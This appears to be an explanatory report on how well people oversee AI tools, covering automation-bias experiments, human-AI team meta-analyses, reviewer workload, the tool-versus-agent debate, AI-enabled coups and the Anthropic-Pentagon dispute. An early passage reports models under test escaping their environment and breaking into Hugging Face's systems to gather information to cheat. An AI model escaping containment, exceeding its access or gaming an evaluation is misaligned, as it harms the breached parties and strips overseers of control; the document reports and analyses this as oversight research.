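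The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger instead of creating new ones. Spying is also very different from causing mass harm. But speed and scale can greatly help an attacker who is searching thousands of systems for a weak one. They also help defenders. After a July 2026 break-in, the AI company Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

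That break-in had no human attacker. According to CSIS, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get information that would help them cheat. OpenAI's staff had not intended this. For some digital attacks, then, software can already carry out much of the attack without a person connecting the steps.

### Who else can refuse?

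An AI company can help stop an attack on someone else by refusing a request or closing an account, as Anthropic did with the spying campaign. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic withholds protein design and some other research biology abilities from general use in its most capable model, although Claude had successfully designed proteins for 14 targets.

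It is less clear how well refusals work. In RAND's tests, the leading closed models, which their companies run themselves, often refused risky biology tasks. But in Zhang and colleagues' study, which used 2025 models, almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it privately, where the company that made it can't see the requests.

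A company may also see only one harmless-looking part of a larger project, like the two hospitals that each published their own patient data. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends monitoring an agent's tool use across many steps instead of judging each message alone. It also warns that safeguards inside individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or bypass them.

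Companies that make DNA to order can check both the customer and the requested sequence before anything physical exists, whichever AI tools the customer used. Screening can miss threats, and its methods have to keep up with sequences designed using AI. Supporters of mandatory screening published an open letter in June 2026. The US government issued a screening framework in 2023, but according to CSIS, an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later.

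## How often do people catch the errors of the tools they supervise?

Officers, doctors and analysts who supervise AI tools in good faith can reject a tool's error only if they notice it, just as a DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order only if somebody notices the danger. Researchers study this by giving people advice from a tool, some of it deliberately wrong, and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. The results vary widely. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists gave the right answer only a fifth of the time when the software was wrong. In another, military cadets switched to the software's wrong answer less than a tenth of the time.

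Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by treating a disease that the software wrongly diagnosed. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm. Doctors using the hospital sepsis tool could often make errors of omission, because the tool missed two thirds of cases.

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious may therefore lead them to miss fewer errors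 but reject more good advice.

### Wrong advice on medical scans

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, cites a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

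*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller study, in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI marked some harmless features as aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Harmless scans called clear, no AI | Harmless scans called clear, false AI alert |
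|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the advice was misleading. The mammogram study compared bad advice with good advice instead of with no advice, so part of the difference in accuracy between the two comes from the help that good advice gives. The brain-scan study included readings without AI, and false alerts didn't change how often its most experienced readers called a scan clear. However, each of its percentages comes from only 30 readings.

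Results are similar in other specialties. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed an AI system's wrong advice even when they had heard that it was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow its mistakes on hard cases.

The mammogram software was wrong in 30% of the later cases, which gave the radiologists many chances to notice that it made mistakes. A hospital would probably stop using a tool that bad. But better tools may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found more automation bias when a tool was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

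### Doctors with a chatbot

Language models give advice fluently and confidently, which could make their wrong answers more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as plausible but notes that the studies it found hadn't tested it directly. Two randomized trials show how doctors respond to errors in a chatbot's advice.

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six invented cases in 75 minutes. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically.

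*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

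NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so some in the flawed group may never have seen the errors. The course didn't fully protect the doctors from being misled, but we don't know whether it helped because the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy on 72 doctors with similar training. Three of the six ChatGPT recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, colored according to its average rating from three other language models. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

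This is the most encouraging of the new results, because a hospital could add such a traffic-light warning cheaply. But the warning relies on other models to do some of the doctor's reviewing. It should work well for errors that researchers plant, since those models had no part in making them, but less well for mistakes that the models share.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a different design with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an airplane as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They saw a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst only after answering, and could then change their answer.

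Participants changed 23% of their answers. People who knew almost nothing about AI switched to match its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a little background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Participants who had done well in the practice rounds, where they got immediate feedback, also switched less often.

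Switching was sometimes right, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct. The participants didn't know that the advice was correct only half the time, which is no better than a coin toss on a two-way question.

Kahn and colleagues later ran the same test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the shapes for themselves, the cadets adopted a wrong AI answer about 8% of the time (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with about 18% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). Both figures are adjusted for differences such as how well participants did during practice.

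The cadets' training in military decisions and AI may explain the difference. They were also volunteers and took the test in 2025, while the public took it in 2022. Nobody's life depended on the answers, and cadets in an introductory course may not behave like officers under pressure to approve a long list of targets.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This is probably an overcount, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the person had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The number of rounds analyzed is close to the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice.

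### When the advice is discriminatory

European law requires human oversight partly to prevent discrimination, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does. For the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in hiring and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

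Some of the professionals worked alone. Others had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that took both into account and favored men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no difference to how often participants followed the AI. They gave the two AIs' advice equally little weight. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, although the AI had an advantage because it had learned from the same applicants it was grading.

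Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that these professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the advice did change who got chosen. Participants without AI favored women, those with the fair AI favored neither gender, and those with the generic AI favored men. The fair AI didn't remove nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to choose the applicants they preferred.

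So people can ignore most of a tool's advice and still pass on its bias. Discrimination is also hard to catch case by case, because choosing a man over a woman once proves nothing, and the pattern shows up only over many decisions. The researchers' longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), therefore recommends monitoring the combined results of people and AI and giving reviewers clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

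In a University of Washington hiring experiment, people received simulated AI suggestions with a controlled amount of racial bias. Their choices mirrored the biased suggestions, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

### Does adding a person improve on the tool?

A reviewer who catches some errors can still make the results worse by overruling the tool when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the arrangements it analyzed, the person made the final decision.

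People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

The average hides a split. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy for different tasks:

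| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The AI got 27 of every 100 birds wrong, and people working with it got only ten wrong, so they must have fixed at least 17 of its 27 mistakes, or 63%. With the hotel reviews, mistakes rose from 27 to 31, so people must have spoiled more right answers than they fixed wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software.

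Suppose a tool is right a share *a* of the time. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Then:

final accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

A reviewer improves accuracy only if (1 − a) × c is greater than a × s, where a is the tool's accuracy, c is the share of its errors the reviewer catches, and s is the share of its right answers the reviewer spoils. For example, a reviewer who spoils 5% of the right answers has to catch more than 45% of the errors of a tool that is 90% accurate, and more than 95% of the errors of one that is 95% accurate. If the tool is 99% accurate, this reviewer would lower its accuracy even by catching every error.

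Reviewing an accurate tool can still be worthwhile, because a cautious reviewer can prevent the worst outcomes even while reducing total accuracy. The formula counts both kinds of mistake equally, but wrongly approving an air strike can kill a family, whereas wrongly rejecting one may only delay it.

The 2024 analysis covered experiments published up to June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. The researchers have since built a self-updating version that covers only generative AI, such as chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from 420 papers as of October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 36th percentile of scores from the better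 partner working alone.

Newer AI therefore hasn't changed the main result. The update does give more support to having people and AI do different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had tried this, too few to show a clear benefit, but in the newer papers it was associated with better results. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. AI agents found and read the papers for the update, and people checked only a small sample of their work.

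### Eighteen seconds or three months

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well Australian passport staff could find an applicant in a list of faces returned by a search, or recognise that the applicant wasn't there. The software searched more than a million passport photographs for faces like the applicant's, and staff had 18 seconds to look through each list of eight. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant.

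| Group | Number tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and other untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check such lists daily | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist face examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The ordinary passport staff had worked at the passport office for 8.2 years on average but did no better than the untrained group. Years of service had no clear relationship with accuracy, and individual scores among all the passport officers ranged from 20% to 85%. The specialists did better mainly because they picked the wrong person less often, which is the mistake that matters most in an arrest. They were just as likely as the others to miss a face that was there.

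In a government test, face recognition software put the right face among its top eight matches about 90% of the time. White and colleagues estimate that the whole system's accuracy falls to about half that once a person has to choose from the list. They attribute this partly to the close lookalikes that turn up when searching a huge database.

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) reports a much better result from a different arrangement. Fifty-seven forensic face examiners had three months to compare difficult pairs of photographs and rate each pair from −3 (surely different people) to +3 (surely the same person). Four algorithms scored the same pairs separately.

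The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect record gives 1. The median examiner scored 0.93 and the best algorithm 0.96. Averaging one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's raised the median to 1, which was better than averaging two examiners' ratings.

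Averaging works because the examiner and the algorithm make different mistakes. If an examiner leans slightly toward "different people" (−1) and the algorithm's rescaled score is +2, the average is +0.5, which favors "same person." If the examiner is confident and the algorithm's score only slightly favors the opposite answer, the average falls on the examiner's side.

Neither the examiner nor the algorithm supervised the other in this arrangement. The examiner never saw the algorithm's score, so it couldn't influence the examiner's judgment, and disagreements were settled by a calculation. This is good evidence for combining people with software, but not for the usual practice of showing someone a match and asking them to approve it.

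The oldest algorithm was about as good as a student, and averaging its judgments with an examiner's was no better than using the examiner's alone. If software gets far enough ahead of people, adding a person's judgment to the software's may eventually stop helping too.

### What successful reviewers have in common

Skill at the task helps in nearly all of these studies, but a job title or a long career doesn't guarantee it. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven "super-recognizers," people with an unusual talent for faces, got 76% on the passport list test, compared with 69% for the specialist examiners and 46% for students. White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by testing them. Adding more people doesn't fully make up for a lack of skill, since the averaged ratings of ten students in the Phillips study were still less accurate than those of one typical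 examiner.

Practice teaches people little if they never learn which of their decisions were wrong. White and colleagues cite research in which feedback improved face matching, and some professionals in the Commission's study complained that they couldn't judge the AI or themselves without it. Real work can also reveal some errors more often than others. A detective may learn in court that he arrested an innocent lookalike, but he will probably never find out that he dismissed a correct match.

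According to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people get worse at comparing faces under time pressure. Over a single long session, they also get much worse at noticing that two photographs show different people. A reviewer's accuracy in the first hour may therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy in the fourth.

Reviewers also need information that didn't come from the tool. A witness choosing from a photo line-up after a face search sees the same resemblance that caused the software's error, and the reviewers of the Minab school could check an old record only against old images. The cadets could compare each airplane with a guide to the correct shapes, but on the harder rounds the picture completely hid one of those shapes, so even a careful person couldn't check the advice.

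Answering before seeing the tool's suggestion probably helps as well. It gives people their own judgment to compare with the advice, and leaves a record of how often the two disagree. People answered first in the airplane and face-pair experiments, which had fairly good results, but these experiments also differed from the mammogram study in many other ways. Neither experiment directly compared answering before seeing the suggestion with answering after, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

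These conditions cost money. An agency that bought a tool to save time may not want its staff to do the whole task themselves before they see the tool's answer.

### When the volume grows

A reviewer's workload can greatly affect how many errors get through. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 10% of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors. Of the 100 wrong recommendations, 40 get through. If the tool makes ten times as many recommendations at the same error rate, and the reviewer catches only 30% of the errors because there is less time for each recommendation, 700 get through.

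| Recommendations | Wrong | Share caught | Wrong ones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 60% | 400 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 30% | 700 |

The volume grew tenfold, but uncaught errors grew more than seventeenfold. To keep them at 40, the reviewer would have to catch 96% of all errors. If the reviewer still caught only 30%, the tool's error rate would have to fall from 10% to less than 0.6%.

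None of these percentages comes from a study, but a falling catch rate is realistic. Reviewing 1,000 recommendations at five minutes each takes about 83 hours. Reviewing 10,000 in the same time leaves 30 seconds for each. One Israeli officer described spending even less, 20 seconds, on each name from Lavender.

The table also leaves out any cases that the tool failed to flag, which a reviewer of its recommendations never sees.

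A second reviewer can help a lot, but only by working independently. If two people each catch 60% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, on average only 16 of every 100 errors get past both. If the second person approves whatever the first one approved, 40 still get through.

Errors are also much rarer in most workplaces than in these experiments, where often 30% to 50% of the advice was wrong. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. They also cite a laboratory study of identity checks in which people were worse at spotting mismatched photographs when only 10% were mismatched. Someone who has approved hundreds of correct results in a row may have stopped expecting a wrong one.

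### One person and one tool

In nearly all of these experiments, one person worked with one tool and could see the mammogram, airplane or face directly. But someone at the end of a chain of tools often sees only what the last tool produced. The judge who signed Robert Dillon's arrest warrant read about a "93% match" but, according to the ACLU, was not told that the match was based on a poor picture.

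The photo-caption experiment described earlier linked several components, but its workers were asked to correct a particular component's output. They didn't have to notice that something was wrong or work out which component had caused it. Those are the hard parts of supervising a chain, and a catch rate from a mammogram study can't predict how well people would do them.

Several reviewers along a chain could do better than one, because a mistake caught early never reaches the later tools. They could also do worse if each assumes another has checked, as some Maven users apparently did when they expected the software to flag old intelligence.

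An agency could find out which of these happens in its own chain. White and colleagues suggest measuring the accuracy of face search operators by secretly adding known matches to the lists they check at work. The agency could apply the same method to a whole chain by planting a known error in the first tool's output, following it through every later step, and recording whether anybody stops it before someone would act on it.

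## Will people stay in the connecting role, and can they refuse it?

Planting errors in a chain tests the people who work in it, so it is useful only while people do that work. An agency could replace them with software. People who study AI were arguing about whether this would happen long before any program could do the job.

### Should AI advise or act?

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a nonprofit that studied the dangers of superhuman AI. He objected that the institute had neglected the simple alternative of building AI as a "tool" rather than an "agent". An agent works out which action would best achieve a goal and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but only displays the answer, and a person decides what to do with it. The discussion post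 *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but lets a driver ignore a route they dislike.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied that route planning is an unusually easy case. Everyone knows what makes a route good, and the driver can see the road. A plan for curing a disease might have thousands of consequences, so the program would have to choose which ones to mention. To choose well, it would need an accurate model of what people care about, and building one is a large part of the problem Karnofsky's proposal was supposed to avoid. A program that predicted how its reader would react to each summary could also end up steering the reader.

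The short post *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend being made an agent. If someone asks an AI for the most effective plan, and the AI is the most effective resource they have, the best plan may be one that the AI carries out itself.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argued that agents will beat tools economically, even if tools are safer. A trading program that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that acts can choose what to look at, compute and learn from next.

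Karnofsky's description fits much of the AI that people have used since 2012, including Maven, which displays a target and a plan and leaves the approval to an officer. But the strike on the school in Minab shows how little protection an officer's approval can give. Yudkowsky's point about summaries explains part of the reason, since an officer who sees a target file has to trust the information that went into it. His worry about software that steers its users is harder to judge from these cases, where the harm came from outdated records and haste.

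Gwern was right about the market. Companies now sell agents widely, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, attributes this to customer demand. The claim about intelligence has a more mixed record. Language models first became broadly capable by learning to predict text that people had written, without acting on anything. For a few years, the most general AI systems mostly answered questions, which neither side had really predicted. Developers then trained them by trial and error on tasks such as coding, which made them much better at working alone.

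### How people restrain a system without catching errors

A reviewer who never notices a mistake can still limit the harm a system does, simply by being slow. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, made more than four million trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. A person making one trade every ten seconds would need about 460 days without sleep to make that many. Somebody would have stopped them by lunchtime. (Slowness can also kill, as it could with the threat warnings that once took half an hour to reach American aircrews.)

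People are also expensive, and a large operation needs a lot of them. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 people in the country. Few governments could afford that. A large staff also includes more people who might object or talk to a journalist. If each of *n* workers has an independent chance *q* of exposing what they are doing, then:

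chance that at least one exposes it = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose an agency reviews 10 million files a year, each worker has 2,000 hours, and one worker in a thousand would expose the program.

| Time per file | Workers needed | Chance that someone exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2,500 | 92% |
| 30 seconds | 42 | 4% |

The numbers are invented, and a real agency could pick its 42 workers for their loyalty, which would lower the chance further. But software that makes each worker 60 times as fast removes nearly all the potential objectors, even though a person still looks at every file.

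*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to seizures of power. Anyone who wanted to take over a country has needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and those people could refuse. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group would no longer need their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues worry most about AI that is openly or secretly loyal to one leader, and about a few people having sole access to the most powerful systems.

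History only partly supports the argument that people in the connecting role can prevent harm by refusing, because people often cooperate. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, the troops went in without him, and he spent years in prison. The surveillance platform in Xinjiang depended on people at every stage, but the detentions still happened. Somebody did leak the records, though, which is how outsiders know about them.

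One person can expose a project, but stopping it by withholding labor is much harder, because everyone who could do the work has to refuse. If an agency has only one possible supplier, and that supplier has a 50% chance of refusing, the agency has the same chance of going without. With four such suppliers deciding independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

### Google leaves Project Maven

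In the spring of 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, which then used AI to sort drone footage. The letter began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen people resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

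The employees had leverage because Google needed them and other firms were eager to hire them. They got what they asked for, but they couldn't stop the project. Palantir, which had no such revolt, took over the work. The version of Maven that helped plan a thousand strikes in a day was developed after Google left. Losing Google may have slowed the program, but there is no good public estimate of how much.

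The refusal didn't last at Google, either. In April 2024 the company fired dozens of employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped the pledge about weapons from its principles. By July 2025 the Pentagon had chosen Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

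### Anthropic refuses two uses

Anthropic was in a stronger position than Google's employees because its model, Claude, was already part of Maven. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, later told reporters at a September meeting that it was a mistake for the department to have been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

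The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

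The company had different reasons for each refusal. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but said that current AI wasn't reliable enough for them and offered to help improve it. The company could therefore drop its refusal on weapons as the technology improves.

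Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction. According to the court, the limits were purely contractual, and the company could not see directly how the Pentagon used its model. The version for national security customers scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the scoring can't block requests. The company had more control when Chinese hackers misused Claude, because it could watch what they were doing and cut them off.

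At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department "had many other vendors to choose from". He gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or invoke a law that could force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

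The war on Iran started the next day, and the military reportedly used Claude in it anyway (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing Claude in those operations (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*). According to Scientific American, technicians had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement had to pass strict security reviews. Models also fail in different ways, so operators who had learned where Claude went wrong had to learn this again for another model.

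The Pentagon found replacements easily. On May 1 it announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks, and it added an eighth a few hours later. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle. The Pentagon has somewhat fewer than eight alternatives, because, as the Miami Herald points out, cloud companies only host the models. The Herald adds that the agreements with the companies that make the models will determine how the Pentagon uses AI in war.

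Michael said that by September 10 about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude, and that Maven had switched months earlier. He also said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men have an interest in making the switch sound painless.

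### Where the court cases stand

The government used two different laws against Anthropic, and the courts have split. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the penalties were illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. She found it undisputed that Anthropic had no secret access to Claude once it was on a military network, so the company could not sabotage it there. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own supplier. The government was likely to appeal, according to Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

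On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it doing national security work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

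The Pentagon lost about seven months of work because of Anthropic's refusal, which also made two possible uses of military AI a public issue. By refusing, the company avoided agreeing to something it thought was wrong, but there is no public sign that it prevented the Pentagon from using AI in either way. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording within hours of the ban, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility over the use of force. The dispute may have helped put those principles in writing, but outsiders can't check whether the Pentagon keeps to them.

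Refusing will probably be harder for the next company. The Pentagon now has several models to choose from, so it can lose any one without much trouble. Under the September ruling, a company that refuses also risks losing other defense business. CCIA, a technology trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can't tell what else might count as a supply chain risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March, but their employers took the work.

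### Software that chooses the tools

An employer has less reason to worry about refusals if software does the connecting. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of this. ChatGPT read a request, split it into steps, used the descriptions on Hugging Face to pick a model for each step, ran the models and wrote up the results. In one example, a user supplied a picture of a boy and asked for a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose, along with a spoken description. Although nobody had previously connected the models needed for this, the system used one to find the boy's pose, another to draw the girl, and others to describe the picture and read the description aloud.

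HuggingGPT was slow and often unreliable, and it worked only with models on one website. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, released in November 2024, lets a model use tools from any developer who follows the standard. Its specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and many programs let users approve a tool once for all later calls.

In the Virtual Lab, which Swanson, Wu and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, researchers used AI agents to design nanobodies, or small antibody fragments, that would bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. A language model acting as the lead scientist assembled a team of other agents, including an immunologist, a computational biologist and a critic. The agents held meetings, chose three specialized programs, including a version of AlphaFold, and wrote the code to run them in sequence.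 They started from four known nanobodies and produced 92 modified ones. In laboratory tests, two looked especially promising against recent variants.

People wrote only about 1% of the words in the project's discussions, but some of their most important contributions took very few words. "Design nanobodies for the new variants", for example, determined everything that followed. People also did a lot of work making and testing the proteins, which added nothing to the word count.

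The four jobs that the ranger did in the lynx chain have moved to software at different rates:

| Chain | Choosing the tools | Translating | Reviewing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx signs | Ranger | Ranger | Ranger | Ranger |
| I-XRAY | Students, once | Software | The wearer, by talking to the stranger | The wearer |
| HuggingGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | The user, who sees the result | Mostly the user |
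| Virtual Lab | AI agents, with some guidance | AI agents | An AI critic and the researchers | The researchers, in the laboratory |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes general-purpose models that did more of the design themselves than the Virtual Lab's language model, which left most of the detailed design to specialized programs. OpenAI's models designed proteins using reasoning and code, and specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs worked, according to UA.News's summary of a *Nature* news report, so a laboratory still had to find out which ones. As general models take over more of the work of specialized programs, there are fewer handovers where a person could step in.

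### What could keep people in place

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect all this to take much longer than the demonstrations suggest. They argue that a system can do a task impressively in a test and still fail too often for a business to rely on it. Organizations also change slowly, and regulation and liability slow them further where mistakes are dangerous. A company that can't control its AI agents has a commercial reason not to use them.

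A rough calculation shows where this argument works best. Paying someone to review each case makes financial sense if:

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of a review

Suppose the software is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each review costs $5. The reviewer is worth paying if an error costs the company more than about $830. If the software's error rate falls to 0.1%, an error would have to cost more than about $8,300. So reviewers will probably disappear first from work where errors cost little, and stay longest in places like hospitals. But the company counts only the costs it has to pay. An innocent person's night in jail costs a police department nothing unless that person sues, so liability law matters because it can make the company or agency pay for the victim's loss.

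Bureaucracy also keeps people in the connecting role. One US official told Vincent that with Claude at home they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, because they couldn't build agents on the Pentagon's platform or connect it to their inbox. That official still has to link the tools because nobody has finished connecting them. The Pentagon was already teaching sailors to build agents in July 2026, so this barrier to automation may not last long.

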